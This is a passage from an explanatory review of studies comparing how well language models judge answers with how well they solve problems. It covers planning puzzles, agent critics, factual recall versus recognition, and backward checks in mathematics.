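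When GPT-4 checked answers with a chain of thought, the loop's accuracy in the Game of 24 rose to 32%, close to the 38% achieved with a sound checker that reported the first error. In graph colouring, the loop's accuracy fell to zero, even though the chain of thought made GPT-4 much better at telling right colourings from wrong ones. It still rejected 71 of the 118 right colourings, and a rejected colouring is lost if the later attempts are wrong.

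### Invented lines and missing preconditions

GPT-4 made frequent mistakes when checking graph colourings, a task that should suit a language model if local checks are easy. In its written criticism of 100 correct colourings, it described a nonexistent line between two points in 72 cases and misstated a point's colour in 29. Only two of the 100 responses were free of such mistakes.

GPT-4 typically claimed that a line joined two points of the same colour when none did. It could find points with matching colours, but it didn't reliably check whether the problem included a line between them. A conventional program avoids this error because it checks only the lines listed in the problem. One invented line is enough to reject a correct colouring, which helps explain why GPT-4 accepted so few.

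In Blocksworld, GPT-4 often gave incorrect reasons for correct verdicts. It rejected 70 of 100 plans in which researchers had inserted an impossible action, but it correctly identified the first impossible action and the precondition that failed in only eight. It also rejected 25 of 40 plans of its own that contained an impossible action, but explained none of them correctly. If it had tracked the blocks' positions from one action to the next, it would have found where each plan failed.

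In the Game of 24, a judge can reach the right verdict even when it miscalculates. GPT-4 rejected 92% of expressions that had one wrong operation, although it calculated the value of fewer than half of them correctly. A miscalculation usually gives some number other than 24, so the judge still rejects the wrong expression. But to accept a right expression, the judge has to calculate its value correctly. This would explain why GPT-4 rejected 21% of the right expressions and accepted only 10% of the wrong ones.

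These details fit the view that the amount of work a check takes determines whether a model judges better than it solves. All four checks are easy for a program, which carries out every step, but GPT-4 often skipped steps. Kawada and Kellis's models had the same trouble with 3-SAT.

### A judge that writes down every state

Several models judge plans much better if the prompt spells out the steps of the check. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave a model at Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro, three instructions for each action in a plan:

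1. Look up the action's preconditions in the rules of the puzzle.
2. Check whether they hold.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting situation.

The model then said that the plan was correct, was wrong, or didn't reach the goal. If it rejected the plan, it tried again, up to ten times, with the earlier plans and criticism in the prompt. The researchers ran the same loop with a sound checker, which they call an oracle, to see how much a perfect judge would have achieved.

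| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker | Share of the checker's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid (finding keys and rooms) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
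| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

On the smallest Blocksworld problems, Gemini's verdicts were almost as useful as those of the sound checker. (That result used eight worked examples of judging and a majority of five verdicts. With the examples but a single verdict, accuracy was 85.5%, or 86% of the checker's improvement.)

The last column shows the share of the possible improvement that the model's own verdicts achieved, so it accounts for the solver doing worse on harder problems. This share was smaller for the harder version of each of the three puzzles. This would be expected if each additional action gives the judge another chance to misrecord the situation, but the harder versions may also differ in other ways.

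The researchers then removed parts of the judging prompt and tested the shortened prompts on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. In each row below, the prompt also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

| Judging prompt | First attempt | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions, no worked examples | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 56.0% | 74.4% |
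| Without the three steps | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Without the instruction to check each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last prompt still asked for a chain of thought, but it improved accuracy by only about a point. The loop made 3,400 calls to the model for the 1,000 problems, compared with 6,100 under the full instructions. Since a plan that passes at once takes two calls, the model must have approved many plans early, including many wrong ones. The chain of thought therefore helped much only when it recorded the situation after each action. Stechly and colleagues had asked GPT-4 only to think step by step about Blocksworld plans, and their loop had not improved.

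Worked examples of judging made almost no difference (79.7% with them, 79.5% without). Taking the majority of five verdicts, with those examples included, raised the result to 84.6%. In most of the remaining mistakes, the model accepted a wrong plan. It rarely rejected a correct plan, unlike GPT-4 in graph colouring.

Self-critique also helped some other models. Without worked examples of judging, it raised GPT-4o's score on problems with three to five blocks from 42.8% to 64.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. Instructions evidently can't replace the ability to carry out each step accurately.

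The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in several ways. Besides giving different instructions, Bohnet and colleagues used a newer model, described the puzzles in a formal planning language instead of English, and gave the solver 16 worked examples. Their experiment refutes the general claim that language models can't usefully judge their own plans, but not the finding that GPT-4 judged its plans poorly when the prompt didn't specify how to check them.

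### Reasoning models as judges of plans

Later models need less guidance. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 whether plans from PlanBench, a standard test, were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time, and GPT-5, a reasoning model set to low effort, was right 99.6% of the time. When GPT-4o was wrong, it had mostly rejected valid plans. It rejected 32% of the valid plans and accepted about 3% of the invalid ones.

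Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description, which a conventional program then checked. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.9%, even leaving out the 7% of cases without a usable verdict, and GPT-4o's fell to 52.1%. If the translation contains a mistake, even a sound checker can give the wrong verdict on the original plan.

PlanBench is an easy test by current standards. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions take at most 16 actions. GPT-5's near-perfect score therefore doesn't show how well it would judge a plan of several hundred actions. Results on StateBench, the test of state tracking described earlier, give some reason for caution about very long inputs in which every change matters.

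Models have improved just as much at producing plans. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems from eight puzzle families, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

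These scores leave less room for a gap between judging and solving on small problems, since a model may do both almost perfectly. The gap could still be wide on large problems, but neither study measured it because neither had the same model solve and judge the same problems.

Gemini's written reasoning also shows why Blocksworld is a poor test of the search view. The model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works and needs no search. Blocksworld is computationally hard only when the solver has to find a shortest plan, and all these experiments accepted any valid plan. A small gap on Blocksworld would therefore not count against the search view, and even a large gap would support it only weakly.

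### Critics inside agents

Many developers now use models to control agents, which are programs that carry out actions one at a time, and add a second copy of the model to review each action. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested this setup on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, and used a sound checker to verify every action. They chose older models that were not trained to reason at length, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, because developers had designed such methods for models of this kind.

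With a critic, average success across four models fell from 23% to 19%. An attempt ended if the agent took an action whose preconditions didn't hold, which happened in 67% of attempts at solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. The critic's rejections also used up the agent's limited steps, so 15% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it.

The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't check the current state of the environment, so it had to reconstruct the situation from the earlier actions. The agents could check the state, but did so before only 7% of their actions. Agents solved at most 40% of the tasks, whereas GPT-4o solved 78% when it wrote out a chain of thought and then a complete plan in advance.

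Models in this study also recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (9%), and they wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440. Their habit of always attempting a plan explains this better than the search view, which holds that impossibility is hard to judge because it may have no short proof. Many of these tasks were impossible for simple reasons, such as a destination city without a truck or a tower that had to form a circle.

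Stronger models don't necessarily gain from a critic either. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), adding a GPT-5.4 judge to a GPT-5.4 agent on 164 airline and retail tasks changed the score for carrying out valid actions by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of −0.018 to 0.030. The judge used 40,700 extra tokens. Another kind of GPT-5.4 agent scored 0.95 without a judge, so there may have been few errors to catch.

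### The same puzzles under unfamiliar names

GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording, both when solving problems and when judging plans. Its solving accuracy fell from 40% on Blocksworld to 4% on Mystery Blocksworld, the renamed version, and the share of correct plans it accepted fell from 85% to 3%. It rejected nearly all the renamed plans, whether or not they were correct.

The familiarity view predicted that renaming could damage judging, and it did here. It is harder to tell whether the gap between judging and solving shrank, because both abilities were close to the bottom of their scales. GPT-4 recovered some of its judging ability when it used a chain of thought, accepting 27% of the correct renamed plans and 3% of the incorrect ones.

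The result is clearer for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the instructions of Bohnet and colleagues, renaming reduced its accuracy on a single attempt from 49.8% to 22.3%. Self-critique then raised it to 37.8%, and a sound checker raised it to 37.3%, which is the same within the margin of error. The unfamiliar names made Gemini much worse at solving but had little visible effect on its judging. This comparison can't detect every bad verdict, since accepting a wrong plan doesn't lower the score if the later attempts would also have failed. Still, it suggests that a model can judge plans without familiar names if it looks up each rule and writes down each result.

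Models can also get gradually worse at solving as more names are changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names that describe Blocksworld situations while leaving the shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% when all were replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but its plans contained more impossible actions and more badly formed ones, so some of the decline may come from trouble writing the new terms correctly.

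Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their 360 problems with random strings. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, and it now has a small effect on the strongest models.

| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

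However, random names don't always make a puzzle unfamiliar. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other puzzles from their structure alone, and could then draw on what it had learned about them. It never identified the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to have protected its scores, since it solved seven fewer problems with random names in both groups. It also wrote much longer chains of thought when the names were random, so the drop in accuracy doesn't capture all of the added difficulty.

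## Recognising facts versus recalling them

Neither naming the capital of France nor judging the answer "Paris" takes any search. If a judge has to recall the capital and compare it with the proposed answer, judging takes the same knowledge as answering, and models should be no better at judging answers about single facts than at giving them. The opposing argument is that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than recalling it. Someone who remembers only that an opera's composer was Italian can't name him but can reject Mozart.

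This advantage can be large, but it can disappear when a model judges its own answers. Suppose a model's vague memory narrows 1,000 possible answers to ten, one of which is right. When the model answers the question, it picks one of the ten and is right 10% of the time. When it judges an answer, it accepts any of the ten, so it always accepts the right answer and rejects 99% of wrong answers drawn at random. But its own wrong answers all come from the ten, so it accepts those too.

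### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps, which also differ in how easily researchers can trace the ability behind each gap to particular training text. The knowledge behind a factual gap may come from a few identifiable sentences. The skill behind a computational gap, as in Sudoku, draws on many scattered examples, and the sources of aesthetic judgement are probably even more scattered.

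This classification doesn't predict which computational tasks have a gap between judging and solving, because it puts long sums and Sudoku in the same class. Its main use is to show why facts suit controlled experiments. A researcher can invent a fact and decide how often a model is trained on it.

### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts about subjects such as medicine and politics. In one, a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training text contained only statements, with no questions or verdicts.

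All the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but couldn't name it when asked. The gap usually closed with more training, though never in the smaller Phi-4 model. The models' errors in predicting the training text, a standard measure of progress, fell steadily throughout and so didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

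The test may exaggerate how early judging developed. According to the paper's appendix, the false statements paired an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject these after learning only that Hoibalbali goes with another strange name. Telling apart the cures for two invented diseases would have been harder.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, but their accuracy at judging them fell more slowly and levelled off higher. This accuracy held up best in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

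### Old answers that survive an update

In another experiment, after the models had learned a fact, Davidson and colleagues changed its answer in all ten training sentences. When asked for the answer, the models switched to the new one and almost never gave the old one, but they accepted both when judging answers. The paper calls this a "multi-verse" state.

The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. A solver has to choose one answer, so a stronger association can displace a weaker one, but a judge considers each answer separately, and both may be familiar. The persistence that protects judging from forgetting may therefore also cause a judge to keep accepting outdated answers. Ordinary text could easily have the same effect, because a report about a company's new chief executive need not mention the previous one.

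Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models had to reject false claims about which song held a given position in a given week. Their odds of rejecting a claim were about 40% lower if the song had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. But this also happened with songs that reached the position in a later week, which aren't outdated answers, so confusion between nearby dates explains the result better than models retaining an old fact.

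### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how often a particular fact appeared in the training data of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared kinds of facts that people write about to different extents: closing values of the S&P 500 index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The models had to supply each figure and, in separate prompts, judge a true and a false version of it. False index values were off by up to 2%, false scores were off by one to ten points, and false lottery results had two of the five main numbers changed.

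The results fell into three regimes:

- With too little exposure, a model can neither supply the fact nor recognise it.
- With more exposure, it recognises the fact but often can't supply it.
- With plenty of exposure, it can do both.

Older events tended to fall into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. The share index reached the third regime earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

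Basketball games from around 2013 are in the middle regime. GPT-5.4 supplied 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. When two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking GPT-5.4 for the score would produce the right one half the time. If asked about each person's score separately, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time, assuming the two verdicts are independent.

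Recognition compares much less favourably with recall when the results are averaged over all three kinds of facts. The judging score in the table's last column is the sum of the two percentages before it, minus 100, so that guessing scores 0.

| Model | Facts supplied correctly | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46 |
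| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues subtract solving accuracy from average judging accuracy and report that the gap is wider for smaller models. They note that the gap isn't corrected for guessing. GPT-5.4 Nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, although its judging is less accurate than a coin toss.

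A model that recalled 45% of the facts, judged those perfectly and guessed about the rest would get a judging score of 45, because guesses add nothing on this scale. GPT-5.4 scored 46, and every other model except Nano also had a judging score within five points of its solving accuracy. So on average, these models judged about as well as if they had recognised only the facts they could recall.

There could still be a real gap in the middle regime that these averages don't show. For the 2013 basketball games, the judging score was 68 and the solving accuracy was 50%, but this difference is imprecise because the researchers sampled only 50 games per year. GPT-5.4's overall gap is close to zero, so its judging score must have been lower than its solving accuracy on some other facts. The basketball gap may also come partly from the test itself, since a model that can recall only that a game was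 low-scoring can reject some false scores but can't give the exact one.

### Facts that models recognise but don't produce

Experiments in which guessing can't create the gap between recognition and recall give better evidence that recognising facts is a separate ability. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a particular book, and drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They ranked the answers to each question in two ways, by how likely the model was to produce each one and by how likely it was to call each one true. Ranking by the model's verdicts worked better for all three models and all four types of question.

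Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. In 1,000 attempts, it usually answered "BMW" and never gave the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses". When judging answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" a 98% chance of being right, but it gave "BMW Group" the same chance, so it recognised the right answer but could not reject the wrong one.

The researchers also trained a probe to judge answers from the model's internal activity. Choosing among the model's own answers with this probe raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A model can therefore contain enough information to recognise a fact and still gain little from judging its own answers, because the right one never comes up. (The probe measures what information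 is present, which the model's own verdicts may not use.)

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar split in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in both directions, for example where Oasis first performed and which band first performed at the Boardwalk club. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for any model and easier for nine. Both directions had the same number of options, so the chance of guessing correctly was the same.

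The strongest models could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that preceded them on Wikipedia, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% when asked directly. Exposure mattered here too, as Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of its stored facts from the most visited pages and 63% from the least visited.

Calderon and colleagues found that a chain of thought helped models specialised in reasoning recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise missed, which should narrow the gap between judging and solving. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning barely changed how many facts models supplied, but they compared low effort with medium effort, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the first small amount of reasoning. Thinking about related facts may also help less with retrieving old share prices than with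 retrieving the names and places in Wikipedia articles.

### Why a model's own mistakes are harder to reject

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested how the source of a wrong answer affects a model's judgement of it. Gemma 3 27B answered 1,929 questions from TriviaQA and then judged its own answers alongside three kinds of wrong answer written by GPT-4o. The prompt didn't tell it which answers were its own, and it accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout. The last column below gives the verifier gain if every wrong answer were of the same kind. It assumes the solver is right 75.5% of the time, as Gemma was on the full set of questions.

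| Source of the wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistake | 59% | 8 points |
| A plausible alternative | 31% | 15 points |
| A related but clearly wrong answer | 11% | 21 points |
| An answer from an unrelated subject | 2% | 24 points |

The same model can therefore look like a mediocre judge of facts or a nearly perfect one, depending on who wrote the wrong answers. Only the first row describes self-verification. Even those 8 points may overstate the benefit, because Gemma judged one answer per question and its judgements may partly reflect how hard each question was. When it could revise its answers after judging them, its accuracy on the full set rose by 3.7 points, close to the gains of 2 to 3 points that Jiang and colleagues found on trivia.

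The comparison also mixes the source of the wrong answers with the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4o's wrong answers covered all the questions, including the many that Gemma could answer, whereas Gemma's own mistakes were all on questions it couldn't answer. If Gemma accepted 59% of the plausible alternatives on the questions it had failed and 22% on the others, the average would also be 31%. Gemma would then be no more likely to accept its own mistakes than other plausible wrong answers to the same questions. Either way, a model's mistakes are concentrated on the questions it is least able to judge.

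A study of questions about medical images suggests why models miss such mistakes when they check answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each solver's mistakes were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. Hiding the proposed answer and making the model solve the question again didn't prevent this, because 79% of the new answers repeated the original mistake or were compatible with it. These questions also require reading an image, so the figures may not apply to questions that only test facts.

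Mistakes that a model repeats every time are especially hard to catch. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated wrong answers that a model gave in all 16 attempts from wrong answers that varied. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts ranked a right answer above a varying mistake 80% of the time, but above a repeated mistake only 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models made fewer varying mistakes but about as many repeated ones.

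Another model can often help when the first keeps giving the same wrong answer. Of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did this, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. But different models' errors still aren't independent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share-index value about three times as often as they would have by coincidence.

Models can catch some of their own errors because they use some information when judging an answer that they don't use when producing it. When Gemma got a question wrong, the confidence it stated afterwards predicted whether it would later reject its answer, but the probability it had assigned to the answer while writing it did not. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, in which a person may recall the wrong name and then notice that it doesn't fit. Training can strengthen this ability. *Do I Really Know?*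 (2026) taught models to check their own answers to trivia questions, and these models withheld more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones than models using a simpler test of their knowledge.

### Reconciling the factual gap with the trivia results

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions, a test built from search queries, because the model had seen those facts often enough to reach the third regime. Frequent exposure can't fully explain the small gains on trivia, because GPT-3.5 still got about a fifth of the questions wrong. The source of the wrong answers explains more, since researchers supplied the false statements in the invented-fact and natural experiments, while Jiang and colleagues had models choose among their own answers.

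In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check directly whether the OLMo 2 models had seen a fact in training, because the developers had published the training text. The largest model (32 billion parameters) correctly answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions about facts in that text. Its verdicts on its own answers were 80% to 84% accurate. The paper treats this as reliable, but accepting every answer would have scored about the same. On events from after the model's release, its verdicts were 53% to 55% accurate, and rejecting every answer would have scored 56%. The smallest model correctly answered 76% of questions about academic facts it had seen, but its verdicts on those answers were only 28% accurate. It must have rejected most of its right answers, so having seen a fact in training doesn't guarantee that a model will judge answers about it well.

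Neither group of experiments varied both exposure and the source of the wrong answers. Researchers could do this with the invented facts by stopping training in the middle regime and having each model judge its own mistakes as well as supplied ones. The calculation with ten remaining candidates predicts a large gap for random wrong answers and little or none for the model's own.

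## Mathematics: checking an answer by a different route

A model can often check a mathematical answer by a different method from the one it used to find it. Finding a number *x* for which *x*³ + *x* = 130 may take some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 5 works by adding 125 and 5. A model should therefore be better at judging such answers than at finding them, provided it checks them this way instead of solving the problem again. When a model misremembers a fact, by contrast, it usually has only the same faulty memory to check the answer against.

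### Four kinds of check

A judge can check a mathematical answer in several ways:

- Recomputing means solving the problem again and comparing the two results.
- A partial check tests one property that the right answer must have, such as its last digit, its unit or its rough size.
- Substitution puts the answer into the conditions of the problem to see whether they hold, as with the 5 above.
- An inverse operation starts from the answer and works back to something the problem gave. Squaring a proposed square root, for example, should return the original number.

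Recomputing an answer saves no work, and partial checks miss some wrong answers, as the last-digit test showed earlier. Substitution and inverse operations are backward checks, which test the answer against something already given. These checks can be thorough and still take less work than recomputing.

Checking an answer by working backward saves work only if the reverse operation is easier than the original one. Squaring a number is easier than finding a square root, so squaring is a good way to check a root. But taking a root to check a square is harder than squaring again, and checking a sum by subtracting one of the numbers takes about as much work as repeating the addition.

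Substituting an answer back into the problem is decisive only if no wrong answer passes the check. The smallest positive number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 is 8. But 23 leaves the same remainders, so substitution can't show that it's wrong. Substituting 3 into *x*² = 9 doesn't show that −3 is missing. If a problem asks how many arrangements are possible, there may be no equation to put the answer into. A proof has no single result to test this way either, so judging whole proofs is a separate problem.

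### Working back to a hidden number

Word problems rarely come with an equation, but a judge can still work backward by hiding one of the given numbers. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a problem that asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. The right answer is 21, but a model might answer 23, the middle number.

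To check the answer 23, the method replaces 69 with *x*, tells the model that the smallest number is 23, and asks for *x*. The model adds 23, 25 and 27 and gets 75, which doesn't match the hidden 69. Starting from 21, it gets 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. A program compares the recovered number with the hidden one, so the model never has to say whether the answer is right, and a wrong answer can't pass just because it seems plausible to the model.

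The method can reject right answers if the hidden number doesn't affect the result. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. She earns $169 over the weekend, but nobody can work out her Friday hours from that.

Rounding causes a similar problem. A group of 100 people needs four 30-seat buses, but so does any group of 91 to 120. A judge that can still see the 100 can check the answer by confirming that four buses are enough and three are not.

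A backward check can also repeat a misunderstanding. A model that overlooks the word "odd" might answer 22, because 22 + 23 + 24 is also 69. If it overlooks the word again when working backward, it recovers 69 and the wrong answer passes. The method is therefore better suited to catching calculation errors than misreadings of the problem.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

A judge can check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, using a method named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, which takes less computation than multiplying them again. Lu and colleagues found that models judged matrix products poorly compared with how well they solved them, and they attribute this to the judge having to redo the multiplication. That explanation applies to judges that check by recomputing, but not to those that use Freivalds' method.

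Suppose a solver claims that *AB* = *C*, where all three matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns. The judge picks a column of *n* random numbers, called a vector *r*, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Multiplying an *n* × *n* matrix by a vector takes *n*² multiplications, and the judge does this three times, computing *B* times *r*, *A* times the result, and *C* times *r*. Multiplying two matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³. For matrices with 100 rows, the judge does 30,000 multiplications instead of a million.

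Here is a small case with a mistake in the last entry of *C*, which should be 6:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\5&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}7&10\\15&8\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Br* is (9, 9), and multiplying that by *A* gives (27, 27). But *Cr* is (27, 31), so *C* is not the product *AB*. Using (1, 0) as *r* would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake is in the second column of *C*, which (1, 0) multiplies by zero.

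A correct product always passes. If *C* is wrong, at least one row of *AB* − *C* contains a nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this number can make the row's product with *r* zero. So if the judge draws each entry of *r* at random from ten possible values, a wrong product passes at most one time in ten, and it passes two independent tests at most one time in a hundred.

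The saving was small in the experiment by Lu and colleagues because their matrices had only four rows. One test takes 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for recomputing. A model that got each multiplication right 99% of the time and made no other mistakes would complete the test without an error 62% of the time and the recomputation 53% of the time. Lu and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step when judging but didn't suggest a method. The low verifier gain on this benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the models could judge large products with Freivalds' method.

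### Backward checks on early models

Weng and colleagues had OpenAI models from 2022 and earlier check their own answers. For each problem, a model produced five candidate answers. The researchers hid each number in the problem in turn and asked the model ten times to recover it from each candidate. They kept the candidate from which the model recovered the hidden numbers most often.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the backward check raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1%. But the 60.8% came from a single solution per problem, whereas checking five candidates for a problem with three numbers takes 150 further attempts. A majority vote among several solutions, with no backward check, raised accuracy to 78.0%. Using the backward check to choose between the two most popular answers added only 0.3 points.

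A separate analysis shows more clearly where the check worked. It covers only problems whose candidates included one right answer and at least one wrong one.

| Problem set | Problems | Random choice | Single solution | Backward check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 73 | 45.6% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| SingleEq (one equation) | 51 | 43.3% | 51.0% | 74.5% |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 77 | 46.9% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
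| GSM8K | 601 | 35.7% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| SVAMP (varied short word problems) | 274 | 39.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 123 | 36.9% | 50.3% | 51.2% |

The check helped most on problems where working back from the answer takes only a short calculation, and it hardly helped on algebra problems. This fits the third view, which ties the gap between judging and solving to how much work the check takes. However, the analysis doesn't include a comparison with a majority vote, so part of the advantage over a single solution could come from having several candidates.

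Jiang, Shi and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in a method called FOBAR. It gives each candidate answer *a* the score

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{P_F(a)\,P_B(a)}.$$

*P<sub>F</sub>* is the candidate's share of votes among ordinary solutions, and *P<sub>B</sub>* is its share of the successful recoveries of hidden numbers. In the odd-number example, 24 of 40 solutions gave 23 and 16 gave 21, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer. But all ten backward attempts from 21 recovered the hidden 69 and none from 23 did, which reversed the result.

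The next table averages accuracy over the same six problem sets, using one standard prompt.

| Way of choosing the answer | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 76.6% | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| Majority vote | 81.4% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| Backward check | 82.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Both (FOBAR) | 83.5% | 86.6% | 91.4% |

The backward check again added only a little to the accuracy of a majority vote, between 0.3 and 2.1 points. FOBAR used more computation than the vote, but sampling more solutions for the vote probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because Jiang, Shi and colleagues found that the vote stopped improving as they added solutions. This is fair evidence that working backward supplied some new information.

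Recovering the hidden number was far from conclusive evidence that an answer was right, because models did so only about twice as often from right answers as from wrong ones. If a number affects the result, a wrong answer should lead back to a different number, so many of the recoveries from wrong answers must involve a second mistake, a repeated misreading or a lucky guess. In tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo with another prompt, majority voting failed 505 times, and in 294 of those failures at least one candidate answer was right. FOBAR reduced the 294 by 54, including 35 on SVAMP and 13 on GSM8K but none on AQuA.

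### A pass-or-fail check that rejects right answers

A more recent method uses backward checks to decide whether a solution needs more work. In *Cognitive Loop of Thought*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhou (2026) have a model solve a problem and split the solution into smaller questions arranged in layers. The model checks the answers by hiding a number and recovering it, starting with the layer that contains the original problem. If every check in a layer succeeds, the model skips the layers below. If a check fails, it looks for the cause and tries again.

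With GPT-4o-mini, this method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.9% to 94.6% and on AQuA from 81.4% to 85.8%. A majority vote among five solutions reached 92.0% and 83.1%, respectively. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the vote scored slightly higher than the method (81.0% against 80.7%).

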